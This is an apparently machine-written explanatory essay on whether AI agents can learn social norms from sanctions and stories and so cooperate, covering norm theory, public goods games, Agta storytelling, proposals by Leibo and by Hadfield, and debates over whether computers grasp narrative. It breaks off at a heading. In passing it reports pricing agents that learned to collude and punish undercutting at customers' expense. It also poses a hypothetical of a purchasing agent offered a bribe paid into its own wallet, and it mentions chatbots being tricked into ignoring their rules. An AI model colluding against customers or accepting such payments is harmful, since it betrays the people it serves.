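# Whether AI systems can reason about social norms and narratives to support cooperation

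## How stories and sanctions help people cooperate

A social norm is an informal rule of behaviour that members of a group expect each other to follow and uphold through approval and disapproval. Examples include queuing, returning favours and paying one's share of a bill. People learn norms partly by watching how others react to what people do, and partly from stories, including gossip, family anecdotes, fables and novels. When people know what their group approves of, and know that the others know it too, they can cooperate where each would otherwise have reason to hold back.

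AI agents now write code, submit documents and help make decisions on people's behalf, and they increasingly deal with one another. The Centre for Human Progress points out in *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) that even when each agent serves its own user faithfully, the agents can together produce results that none of the users wanted. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether AI systems understand norms and stories as people do, and whether this would make them cooperate. They take many of their concepts and games from the study of people.

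### What a norm consists of

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, asks the reader to imagine being the last person alive. Chairs would still exist, but norms would not, because a norm exists only while people hold certain beliefs about each other.

On Bicchieri's account, a person follows a social norm when she holds two beliefs and prefers to follow the norm on condition that she holds them. The first belief, an empirical expectation, is that enough people in her group follow the norm. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of them think she ought to follow it and may punish her if she doesn't. How many people are "enough" varies with the norm and the person. Social norms differ from moral ones because the preference to follow them is conditional. For example, "nobody pays" is a passable excuse for not paying dues, but no one accepts a similar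 excuse for murder.

A convention is a shared way of doing something that each person prefers to follow as long as others do, such as driving on a particular side of the road. Unlike a norm, it needs only the empirical expectation that others will comply. A driver who learns that everyone keeps left wants to keep left too, whether or not anyone would disapprove if she didn't. Bicchieri argues that norms arise where individual and group interests conflict, so the mere belief that others comply may only increase the temptation to cheat.

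Sanctions counter that temptation. A sanction is any response that makes a violation costly, from a frown to exclusion or a fine. (Bicchieri also counts praise and status as positive sanctions.)

The three conditions do not include the follower's own opinion of the norm, and Bicchieri predicts that when this opinion conflicts with what the follower thinks others expect, the follower will act on the expectation. A group can therefore keep up a rule that most of its members privately dislike, because each mistakes the others' obedience for agreement. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Publishing everyone's true opinion may not end the rule, since each person also needs to be sure that the others will change and that nobody will punish the first to stop. To predict a group's behaviour, a person or an AI system therefore has to know what the members think the other members think,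 because a poll of private opinions can give the wrong prediction.

### A game with forty tokens

A public goods game illustrates the conflict between individual and group interests. It is a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Four players get 10 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of what each put in.

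If all four players contribute their 10 tokens, the pool of 40 grows to 60 and each player leaves with 15. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If one player keeps her tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, the pool of 30 grows to 45 and everyone receives 11.25. The three contributors leave with that amount, while she leaves with 21.25 because she also kept her original 10. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free-riding, and in this game it always leaves a player with more tokens than contributing would. Each token in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens, and a quarter of that, 0.375, goes back to the giver. She therefore loses 0.625 on every token she contributes, whatever the others do, even though the group as a whole gains half a token.

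A fine can make contributing the better choice for a player if she expects to lose more than 0.625 in fines for each token she withholds. That expected loss depends on both the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught, so a fine that is imposed only half the time has to exceed 1.25 per token.

An official who fined every withheld token would make contributing the best choice in all circumstances. Social sanctions are less dependable, because they come from the other members, who seldom punish a breach of a rule that none of them keeps. Take an expected fine of 0.8 per withheld token, which the players impose only when they are contributing themselves. One player's earnings then look like this:

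| One player's choice | The other three contribute everything | The other three contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes 10 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Contributes 0, no sanctions | 21.25 | 10 |
| Contributes 0, with the norm in force | 13.25 | 10 |

If the others contribute, she now earns 15 by contributing and 13.25 by withholding, so she should contribute. If they contribute nothing, she should still keep her tokens, since a lone contributor ends up with 3.75. The game now has two stable outcomes, and her best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the problem, to argue that a norm turns a social dilemma into a coordination game, in which cooperation holds as long as people expect it to hold. A norm can therefore collapse without anyone's tastes changing, if enough people stop expecting the others to comply.

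Fining, though, also costs the person who does it. Suppose a player must spend one token to take three from someone else. Spending three tokens on the free-rider takes nine from her, more than the 6.25 she gained by withholding. If she then contributes in the next round, her ten tokens bring each of the others 3.75. The punisher comes out 0.75 ahead, while the two who didn't punish keep the full 3.75, so each player has a reason to leave the punishing to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls this a second-order public goods problem. A further norm that obliges people to punish doesn't really solve it, since that norm would also need enforcers.

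People still punish often enough to matter. The same entry describes experiments by Reuben and Riedl (2013) on groups whose members differed in wealth, in how much they could contribute, or in how much they gained from the pool. Without punishment, every group drifted toward free-riding. With it, a substantial share of the groups contributed as much as they could, and others settled on contributions that were fair relative to one another. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports a 30-day game in which players could contribute to avert a collective loss. Norms both predicted and causally affected cooperation, and a higher risk produced stronger norms that eroded less when the risk later changed. The experimenters first ran this design in 2018 and repeated it during the first wave of Covid-19. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation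 and social norms* reports that the link between norms and cooperation generally held, and that the pandemic itself had little effect.

Stories and sanctions can sustain bad rules as well as good ones. Boyd and Richerson argued in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences, so different groups end up enforcing different customs through accidents of history. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) builds on that argument and cites a survey of sharecropping in over 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, yet the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. A newcomer could not have worked out the local split from first principles and would have had to ask or watch. Bicchieri gives the example of honour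 killings, which families carry out largely because they expect ridicule and ostracism if they refuse, even though all of them might be better off under some other arrangement.

### What stories add

Learning norms from sanctions alone would be slow and painful. A person who discovers rules by breaking them is punished each time, and some violations are so rare that she may never witness one. A narrative, meaning an account of agents who act for reasons and of what follows, provides the same information second-hand by showing whether other characters approve of an action and how it turns out. Listeners still have to infer the lesson, and they may infer different ones. *Lessons Without Borders* (Wu and Piper, 2026) notes that one reader of Aesop's fable about the ant who refuses to feed the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, while another may conclude that those with resources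 should share.

Telling a story to a group also helps people coordinate, an effect central to the theory in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues, 2017). Cooperation can fail even when nobody is tempted to free-ride, because people do not know what the others will do. Each person needs to know how to act and to know that the others know it too. A story told to the whole camp can provide both, since every listener learns the rule and learns that the neighbours have heard it. In Bicchieri's terms, the storyteller supplies normative expectations.

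To get any of this from a story, a listener has to see why the characters act as they do. The philosopher Daniel Hutto (2007) thinks this ability itself comes from stories. *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis* starts from the observation that people rarely need to think about each other's reasons, because familiar roles and rules guide them through most encounters. They start asking for reasons when someone acts oddly, especially when someone seems to break a norm. A reason, in Hutto's sense, is at least a belief and a desire that fit together. For example, a man eats yoghurt for breakfast because he wants to be healthy and believes yoghurt will make him so.

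Children understand desires and beliefs before they can combine them to explain actions. Two-year-olds understand that people want different things. Some years later they pass the false-belief test, in which a puppet leaves the room, someone moves the biscuits to another cupboard, and the child has to say where the puppet will look for them. Many psychologists treat passing this test as the last step. Hutto objects that attributing a belief is still far from explaining an action, and he cites research in which five-year-olds who had the simple concept of belief could not yet use it to work out other people's perspectives. He argues that these children don't yet know how beliefs and desires interact with each other and with emotions, character and circumstances.

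The narrative practice hypothesis is that children acquire this knowledge by hearing and discussing stories about people who act for reasons. Little Red Riding Hood wants her grandmother to feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she sets off through the woods. She mistakes the wolf for her grandmother, and runs when she discovers the truth. Each of her actions follows from something she wants and something she believes. Stories like this give the child many worked examples rather than a list of rules, and Hutto calls these examples a "training set". Adults also pause to ask the child "Why do you think X did that?" and correct the answers.

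Tollefsen's review of Hutto's book *Folk Psychological Narratives* focuses its objection on this last detail. She looked through her own children's books and found that they gave very few reasons for what the characters do. The Curious George books, for example, describe what George the monkey does and leave the reader to infer why. If a child gets from "George did this, and then that" to "George did it because he wanted something", it is probably because of the adult's questions, in which case the child is learning from conversation what Hutto says children learn from narrative. Tollefsen also doubts that most children have an attentive adult reading to them, and Hutto admits he has no precise data on how many such stories children encounter.

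The objection seems right about picture books, but as Tollefsen herself allows, it does less to weaken the broader claim that children learn about reasons from other people rather than being born knowing about them. There is also some cross-cultural evidence, mainly about the earlier stage. *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology* (2016) concludes that storytelling that mentions mental states is associated with cultural differences in when children begin to understand false beliefs, but does not appear to play the key role. Learning the words for mental states matters more. Hutto could accept this result, since he regards understanding false belief as a separate and simpler achievement. The article also prefers his account for the ambiguities of everyday life.

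### Storytellers among the Agta

The best-known field evidence on whether stories make groups more cooperative comes from the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the north-east of Luzon in the Philippines. Over three nights, three elders told Smith and colleagues four stories that they normally tell children and each other. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who should light the sky, find they are equally strong, and agree to divide day and night. In another, a monkey leads the animals in a plan to kill a giant. His friends congratulate him, then remind him that an eagle could still eat him. The researchers read the first as a story about equality between the sexes and the second as one about keeping leaders humble. They also coded 89 stories from seven foraging societies and found that about 70 per cent dealt with social behaviour.

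Next they compared camps. They asked 297 people in 18 camps to name their camp's best storytellers, and measured each camp's storytelling skill by the average share of nominations per person. To measure cooperation, they had 290 adults play a game with rice. In private, each player saw photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token per camp-mate, worth 125 grams of rice, or roughly a meal. For each token, the player chose whether to keep the rice or give it to a named person. On average, players kept 62.6 per cent. The Agta get rice from farming neighbours, not from foraging, which might have made the game artificial, but *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that sharing in the game corresponded to real food-sharing.

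Camps with more storytelling talent gave away more rice. Each additional percentage point in the nomination measure was associated with 2.2 percentage points more rice given to others, after adjusting for camp size, kinship and district. The measure ranged from 3 to 21 per cent, so the fitted line implies a gap in giving of nearly 39 points between the camps with the lowest and highest scores. That would be a very large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 18 camps, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 69 points.

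Good storytellers also benefited personally. When people named those they would most like to live with, skilled storytellers had about twice the odds of being chosen as others did, while a reputation for fishing raised the odds by half. Skilled storytellers also had 0.53 more living children on average, after adjusting for age, sex and camp.

The Agta data fit the theory but do not yet establish it, because the study is correlational, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Camps that already get along may simply tell more stories. The team checked one version of this possibility in a subset of camps where they had data on how often people met, and the association held. But they measured reputations, not how much storytelling went on, so the results cannot show which stories people heard or whether the cooperative content mattered. People may just like living near someone entertaining. The researchers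 suggest a more direct test, in which some people hear a cooperative story before they play and the experimenter sees whether they then cooperate more.

### Three questions about machines

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They write by predicting one token after another. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error in which actions followed by reward become more likely. Developers use it to refine language models and to train agents that do not use language.

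There is some reason to expect both methods to pick up part of what people know. Hutto argued that a brain could easily find the pattern of beliefs and desires in stories, since even simple artificial neural networks had learned grammatical structure from examples. Language models have far more examples to learn from. For sanctions, Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any undercutting with a temporary price war, which enforced cooperation among them at the customers' expense.

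People identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their community from an early age, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). People seem to acquire these abilities together, but it is safer to assess each one separately in an AI system, because evidence of one may not be evidence of another.

Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people approve of. Researchers can test how well a model has learned these norms by comparing its judgements with people's.

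The sharecropping villages show why an AI system needs to be able to learn new norms as well as know common ones. In an unfamiliar group, it would have to notice whom others disapprove of, work out which behaviour caused the disapproval, and adjust its own behaviour. Researchers call this ability normative competence.

For cooperation to result, an AI system has to act on norms as well as know them. Even people often know a norm and dodge it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving members of the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people, hunted alone to avoid sharing the catch, although they knew the norm required it. Bicchieri and Chavez found similar behavior in a 2010 laboratory experiment. One player could divide ten dollars evenly, keep eight of them, or let a coin toss decide between those two splits. Most participants believed that others would consider both the even split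 and the coin toss fair. Players used the coin most when the recipient would know about it. When the recipient could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, the most common decision was to keep the eight dollars.

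## What theory says a machine would need

Researchers disagree about what a machine would need to learn a group's norms and act on them. Some think language models already have the right design, because people also act by continuing familiar patterns. Others hold that an agent must also keep track of what the people around it are punishing, or work out which rules those people could agree to. The literary scholar Angus Fletcher denies that a computer can follow a story at all. If he is right, machines cannot learn norms from stories, which is one of the main ways people learn them. Experiments can test the predictions of each position.

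### Completing the pattern

Economists usually explain norm-following as a calculation in which a person lists her options, estimates the consequences of each, including any sanction, and takes the one with the highest expected value. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people instead predict what someone like them would do, and then do it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a rival to rational-choice theory. Both papers model a person as if she had a language model in her head. The 2024 paper adds that this need not be how people "really are", as long as modeling them this way proves useful.

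Leibo and colleagues give the example of a woman called Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. Her memory supplies the facts that she is hungry and likes apples. The observation and memories form a short text, which they call the global workspace, a neuroscience term for what the mind is currently attending to. A pattern-completion network, which serves as the language model, receives this text with the question "What does Alice do next?" and continues it. The most likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple, and that prediction becomes her action. Formally, the action is a sample from p(action | workspace), where p is the network. Her memory then stores the episode, which can influence her later actions.

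Small edits to the text change what Alice does. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would deter her more strongly and come to mind in many more situations. If a plate replaces the banana, she needs no memory to stop her from eating the plate, because the network has already learned that people don't eat plates.

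Before acting, Alice can also ask herself a series of questions, and each answer becomes part of the text she uses to answer the next. In the sequence most important to the theory, she asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and finally "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" In the theory, weighing costs and benefits is just another learned sequence, which economists and managers follow partly because their colleagues would disapprove if they didn't. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people, as evidence that expertise can work without weighing costs and benefits. The experts did not know some of the trade-offs in the design of their own bows, and most justified their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way".

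On this account, a sanction is social information that reverses which of two actions is more likely, and it does not have to leave anyone worse off. For example, someone about to take a phone call in a library hears a reader grumble about the last person who did, and goes outside. The grumbling changed the bystander's behaviour even though it never reached the offender. A remark to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately works the same way. A norm exists when a large group of people, most of them strangers to one another, conventionally approve or disapprove of some behaviour in this way.

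Leibo and colleagues divide norms into explicit and implicit ones. People can state an explicit norm as a rule, such as a law or a proverb, and it affects them only when they have it in mind. In a language model, the equivalent is an instruction in the prompt. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are stored in the connections of the neural network. People follow them without thinking and notice violations at once, but cannot say exactly what the rule is. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one, much as further training builds a behaviour into a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

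When an explicit norm conflicts with an implicit one, people usually follow the implicit one. A person can argue herself out of an explicit obligation to give to charity, for example, by reflecting that richer people don't give either. Implicit norms resist argument, good or bad, and change only with repeated experience. Leibo and colleagues see the same pattern in AI systems, where training a behaviour into the weights works more reliably than asking for it in the prompt.

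The 2024 paper explains why this should make language models good at norms, using a problem that AI safety researchers posed in 2016. A cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. The researchers imagined a robot that maximises a reward, so someone would have had to write "clean the room, subject to common sense" as a formula. A language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to somebody, and its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. When such a system fails, Leibo and colleagues expect it to stop acting in its assigned role, as happens when a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules.

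One conjecture from the theory is that newcomers adopt a group's existing norms by watching whom its members sanction. If so, a language model that joins an unfamiliar group should pick up the group's rules from what it observes there, without retraining or rewards for getting them right. But if implicit norms take precedence, the model should also tend to revert to its trained habits where the group's rules contradict them. Experiments are needed to measure how strong each tendency is.

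These predictions matter because much of the rest of the theory is hard to refute. Leibo and colleagues call it simpler than rational choice because it needs no utility function, a list of numbers for how much a person values each outcome. However, the network is trained on a whole culture's worth of text, so the training data contains the assumptions that economists would write down. The network can also imitate a profit-maximiser if the workspace contains the goal of maximising profits, so almost any behaviour fits the theory after the fact. Leibo and colleagues accept that they can say little about how culture began. They also restrict the theory mainly to dealings between strangers, whereas many experiments on cooperation pair the same two players for repeated rounds.

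### Reading the group as it stands

Leibo and colleagues point out that a model trained only on text from 1950 would learn different norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. Any model in use has a milder form of this problem, because groups keep changing after its training ends and many of them never wrote their rules down. This problem is central to a 2026 essay by Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which builds on a theory that Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012.

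Hadfield and Weingast assume that everyone is self-interested and ask why people punish rather than why they comply. If the members of a group reliably punish the same things, self-interested people will comply. Third parties, meaning people the violation did not harm, must carry out the punishment, and they must apply the group's standard rather than their own. The result is an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. Hadfield and Weingast call it a normative social order.

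People can punish the same things only if they have a shared source for what counts as wrong, which Hadfield and Weingast call a classification institution. In a small foraging band, this may just be talk about who has been behaving badly, and an outsider can learn the classification only by watching and asking. Larger and more varied societies have more disputes about what counts as wrong, so they need a recognised body, such as a court, to settle them.

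Such a body has power only if ordinary people act on its rulings. Hadfield and Weingast show that its rulings therefore have to be stable, clear, general and impartial. Legal philosophers have long praised these qualities as parts of the rule of law, but here they are needed to get people to punish together. A group with a trusted institution can also change a rule without falling into disorder. For example, when seat belts became mandatory, most drivers eventually wore them.

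The theory still has to explain why anyone would make a personal sacrifice to punish wrongdoers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats this as an open question. People may have an innate taste for punishing, or they may punish because others would punish them if they didn't. Hadfield and Weingast add that punishing may signal continued support for the order, which helps keep it from collapsing. If either of the last two explanations is right, machines could take part without sharing human instincts.

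Hadfield and her co-authors doubt that giving an agent the right rules in advance would be enough. They borrow an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who suggested testing an AI by telling it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The agent would have to choose a product, set prices, sign contracts and perhaps hire people, and at each step it would meet norms that its user never mentioned. No user could foresee all of these situations or say what to do in each. Economists have long made the same point about contracts, which people complete by relying on outside laws and customs. But laws and customs have to be general, so they also leave gaps that somebody fills only when a case comes up.

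The essay illustrates this with an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. There are thousands of suppliers, too many for a person to check each choice, and the retailer has told the agent to go by price, quality and reliability. Then the messages start to arrive:

- An elected official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. In another version, the official's complaint is that the supplier uses unfair labour practices.
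- A long-standing supplier faces accusations on social media of not paying taxes. Alternatively, a lower court has found it guilty.
- A supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer over an old debt, and wants the money before delivering the current order.
- A prospective supplier's salesperson makes negative remarks about a racial group, or about a political party.
- A supplier with a record of late deliveries offers a lower price, or a false report to regulators about a competitor, or a payment into the agent's own cryptocurrency wallet.

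An agent can settle almost none of this by comparing price, quality and reliability, and changing a few words of the scenario can change the answer. A language model's general knowledge is probably enough for it to refuse the bribe. That knowledge helps less with the salesperson, because communities could reasonably differ. One might expect the retailer to avoid a firm whose staff insult a racial group, while another might hold that a salesperson's opinions have no place in a purchasing decision. The agent has to find out which view its own community holds.

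The essay formally measures how well an agent adapts to the norms of a group it joins. A classification C marks every action in every situation as permissible or not, and a sanctioning scheme σ describes how others respond to violations. The newcomer knows neither, so it starts with beliefs about which combinations of C and σ are likely and revises them as it sees reactions. It is normatively competent to within ε if, across the range of groups it might join, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew the rules from the start. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it, ε cannot fall to zero. The essay suggests that real groups may be easier than this, because they have recognisable institutions and enforce many rules, including "silly rules", whose content affects nobody's welfare.

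Competence alone could produce an agent that breaks norms whenever it expects to gain from doing so. In the game with forty tokens, a player gains 0.625 for each token she withholds. Suppose the fine is 0.8 per token but the others impose it only half the time, so she expects to lose 0.4. A competent agent that cares only about its earnings will withhold, for an expected net gain of 0.225 per token. The essay therefore defines a separate property, normative compliance, measured by comparing how many punishable acts the agent commits, caught or not, with how many it would commit if it behaved as the group's equilibrium requires.

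The two theories also differ on this example. If Leibo and colleagues are right, an agent that has learned that contributing is what people like it do should keep contributing when nobody is looking. A self-interested agent of the kind Hadfield and Weingast describe would consider its chances of getting caught. Experimenters can test which theory fits an agent by keeping the norm fixed and varying the chance of detection. People seem to fall somewhere in between, judging by how players in Bicchieri and Chavez's experiment used the coin when the recipient would know about it.

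Hadfield and her colleagues' account implies that a model can have extensive information about common norms and still do badly in a group with unusual or changing rules, unless it tracks sanctions. Access to an authority it can query should help, and they propose creating such authorities, which they call model specification institutions. For example, a retailers' trade association could commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure when they choose suppliers. The association would publish a document and worked examples. A jury would decide unclear cases, or a system that predicts the jury's verdicts would answer agents' queries while they work.

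They also want AI agents to punish, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. If agents did much of the world's buying and did not punish, dishonest firms would have less to fear. This is the most contestable part of the proposal, because punishment can hold almost any rule in place. In a community that practises honour killing, an agent that read the sanctions accurately would learn to shun the families that refuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay guards against this by requiring the classification institutions to be democratic, but that is an additional requirement, since nothing in the equilibrium itself distinguishes good rules from bad ones.

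### What those affected could agree to

The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues describe how people judge when an exception to a rule is acceptable. They start from contractualism, the philosophical view that a rule is justified if the people it affects could agree to it. Negotiating with everyone affected is rarely practical, so Levine and colleagues argue that people use substitutes that take less time and effort, a theory they call resource-rational contractualism. Most of the time people follow the existing rule. When it seems not to fit, they imagine what the parties would agree to if they could discuss it. A customer who has already bought soup and comes back for a spoon can usually go to the front of the queue, since hardly anyone would mind waiting five seconds, but someone who wants to order lunch for six cannot. People can tell these cases apart even if they have never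 learned a rule that covers them.

Another substitute is to ask "What if everybody did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether people reason this way about actions that are harmless if a few people do them but disastrous if many do. In one case, a new fishing hook would wipe out the fish if too many people used it. Participants found it less acceptable for one man to use the hook when many others also wanted to, although his own catch would do no more damage. Neither the consequences of his action nor an existing rule explains the difference. Children showed a similar pattern.

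Counting only the people who would want to do the same thing also avoids an old objection to asking "What if everybody did that?" If everybody became a dentist, nobody would grow food, yet becoming a dentist is not wrong. Few people want to become dentists, so the reasoning does not rule it out.

In the game with forty tokens, all four players would like to free-ride, but all would be worse off if they all did. An agent that reasoned this way would contribute even without fines or observers. But it might keep contributing while the other three free-rode, and leave with 3.75 tokens, so it would still need to watch what the others do. Agreement also can't settle everything, because landowners and labourers might accept several ways of dividing a harvest, and a newcomer would still have to find out which one the village uses.

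Experimenters can test whether a language model understands rules in this sense by inventing a situation that no text describes and varying how many people want to take the same action, while keeping the harm of a single action constant. If it does, its judgements should shift with the number of people, as human judgements do. A model that had only memorised verdicts would be unlikely to respond to that number.

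In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply contractualist ideas to the question of what AI systems should be aligned with. Developers commonly try to align a system with the preferences of its users or of people in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, some of which people cannot weigh on a single scale, and that the standard theory of rational choice does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning each system with norms appropriate to its social role, which all the relevant stakeholders would negotiate. For example, an AI tutor that gives a pupil the answers may satisfy the pupil's preference but fail in its role as a tutor.

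Leibo and colleagues also think that appropriate behaviour depends on the role, so a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service agent. They doubt that a society has any shared objective for AI to align with, because they think societies hold together by managing conflicts that argument cannot remove. However, they use "appropriate" to mean what a community actually approves of, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mean standards that the people affected could endorse. The second approach offers grounds for rejecting a cruel norm even if the community approves of it, but someone must decide who counts as affected and what to do if those people cannot agree. A model that only imagines the negotiation may also misjudge what the absent people would accept.

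### Can a computer follow a story?

All of these accounts require a machine to understand why people act as they do. Fletcher argues that no computer can. He published what he called a logical proof in the journal *Narrative* in January 2021, and a popular version soon after, Nautilus' *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*. The argument has five steps:

1. Stories depend on causal reasoning. Plots and characters' motives are chains in which one thing leads to another, and so is a narrator's style.
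2. Brains can reason about causes because neurons pass signals in only one direction. When neuron A activates neuron Z, the brain is thinking "A causes Z".
3. A computer does all its thinking in its arithmetic logic unit, a part of the processor that applies the operations AND, OR and NOT to ones and zeros.
4. These operations produce only equations, which can be read in either direction. "A equals Z" means the same as "Z equals A", so it cannot express the thought that A causes Z.
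5. Computers therefore cannot reason about causes, and so they cannot read or write literature. Because the limit lies in the hardware, no amount of data or clever software will remove it.

Fletcher regards the brain as a machine, but one that can do more than logic. He does not claim that people have a soul or a creative essence that machines lack. *A new method for training creativity*, a 2022 paper that sets out the wider theory, defines narrative as actions in causal sequence and contrasts it with computation.

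The first step is plausible, and it fits Hutto's view that stories teach children how beliefs and desires lead to actions. The second confuses the direction of a signal with the idea of a cause. A brain can represent that night follows day without concluding that day causes night, and its neurons fire in one direction whether or not it draws that conclusion. The fourth step has a similar flaw, because a medium does not need to have the properties of what it represents. The ink in a copy of Little Red Riding Hood doesn't cause anything to happen to the grandmother. Similarly, a program can record that the wolf's deception led to the girl's mistake, and not the other way round, whatever its circuits are like. Logic gates are also not generally reversible, since one cannot tell from an AND gate's output of 0 which inputs were 0.

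Fletcher also appeals to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A shop's records may show that people who buy toothpaste also buy toothbrushes, but neither purchase causes the other. Customers buy both because they want clean teeth, and Fletcher says a computer cannot tell this kind of correlation from causation. Pearl did argue that correlations alone do not reveal causes, but that limits what people can learn from such records too. Pearl also developed a calculus for working out the effects of an action from a diagram of what causes what. In Nautilus, Fletcher accepts that the calculus works but says a computer could not run it alone, because people must perform some of its core functions. He does not say which functions, but someone does have to supply the diagram. Experiments can test whether a language model can do so.

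*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports that the models of that time did well when a story presented its events in causal order and worse when it did not. They also relied on general knowledge about the world instead of the story's content, and their accuracy fell as stories got longer. Treating whatever comes first as the cause is an error, though it is close to the one in Fletcher's second step. The models did better when the researchers told them to first work out the causal diagram, which is the input Pearl's calculus needs.

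*How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) examined a subtler cue, whether a verb presents an event as finished ("wrote") or still under way ("was writing"). The models mostly agreed with people on typical cases but differed sharply from them on unusual ones. Larger models drew more human-like conclusions about causes than smaller ones, although less robustly than people. Large and small models run on the same kind of hardware, so size should have made no difference if the obstacle lay in the logic gates.

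Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins replied to Fletcher in *Narrative* in January 2022. They had been training the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the works of single authors. Elkins (2026) recalls in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* that the models produced distinctive voices and complex metaphors. She also recalls that in related experiments with drama, they sustained dialogue and character development for a page or two. Chun and Elkins concluded that literary ability in AI was "not too far off".

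Fletcher replied in the same issue with *Why Computer AI Will Never Do What We Imagine It Can*. He had already conceded in the popular version that a machine might handle narrative, but only if it did not rely on electronics. Benzon (2022) skimmed the three articles and, in *Can computers do narrative?*, lost patience with both sides. He thought the debate was pointless while nobody understood narrative well in either neural or computational terms.

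Fletcher has since extended the argument to planning. In the Ohio State Alumni Magazine interview *Ohio State's Angus Fletcher*, he says that the limits of logic gates are permanent and that AI can't make plans because "plans are plots are stories". He also says that AI has no desires and does nothing until someone prompts it.

His predictions were clear enough to check, and the main ones have failed. He wrote in Nautilus that no computer would ever write a short story, and that computers could at best produce "word soups" without coherent plots. Elkins describes an analysis by Rettberg and Wigers (2025) of 11,800 stories by AI. The stories were monotonous. In country after country, the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. But this is a plot, since the character has a problem, acts on it and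 changes the outcome. Language-model agents also make plans, and people now rely on them to break large programming jobs into steps and carry them out. These agents usually get their goals from someone else's instructions, but that doesn't show they can't reason about causes.

Elkins now defends a narrower claim, that AI handles logical causation well but struggles with what she calls narrative causation. In good fiction, events surprise the reader when they happen but seem inevitable afterwards. Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy seem badly matched at the start of *Pride and Prejudice*, but by the end the reader can see the earlier clues that they would suit each other. Elkins argues that a language model cannot work backwards from such an effect because it writes one token at a time. That may be too strong, since a model can outline first or revise a draft, as human authors do. She does not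 expect the limitation to last. She also suspects that some of the dullness of AI fiction comes from training models to avoid conflict and controversy, rather than from their basic design.

To learn norms from stories, an agent has to read well, even if it can't write a good novel, and one of Elkins's points applies to reading too. Stories often make a minor detail important much later, so the reader has to reconsider it. As evidence that this is hard for models, she cites NoCha, a 2024 benchmark on which accuracy was 59.8 per cent for questions that a single sentence could settle and 41.6 per cent for those that required the whole book. The models tested are now well out of date, but the same difficulty arises outside fiction. For example, a supplier may lose customers months after breaking a promise, without being told why. To learn from this, an agent has to work out which earlier action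 the customers were punishing.

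## Do models know what people approve of?

The simplest way to test a language model's knowledge of norms is to describe something a person does and ask how others would judge it.

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020), an early dataset of this kind, pairs everyday situations with rules of thumb, which are short statements of what people expect, such as that a certain act is rude. The researchers wanted models to reason about situations they had not seen. This is difficult because even one person can hold rules of thumb that conflict. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts. *CORDA* (2026) groups Delphi with tests that mainly compare a model's answers with labels or preferences supplied in advance. NormBank (2023) focuses on norms that depend on the situation.

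*Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compiled 12,383 questions about social norms, based on the school curriculum, and reported that earlier models had scored little better than chance. Many datasets of this kind sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, which hides how strongly people disapprove and how much they disagree.

### Predicting the average American

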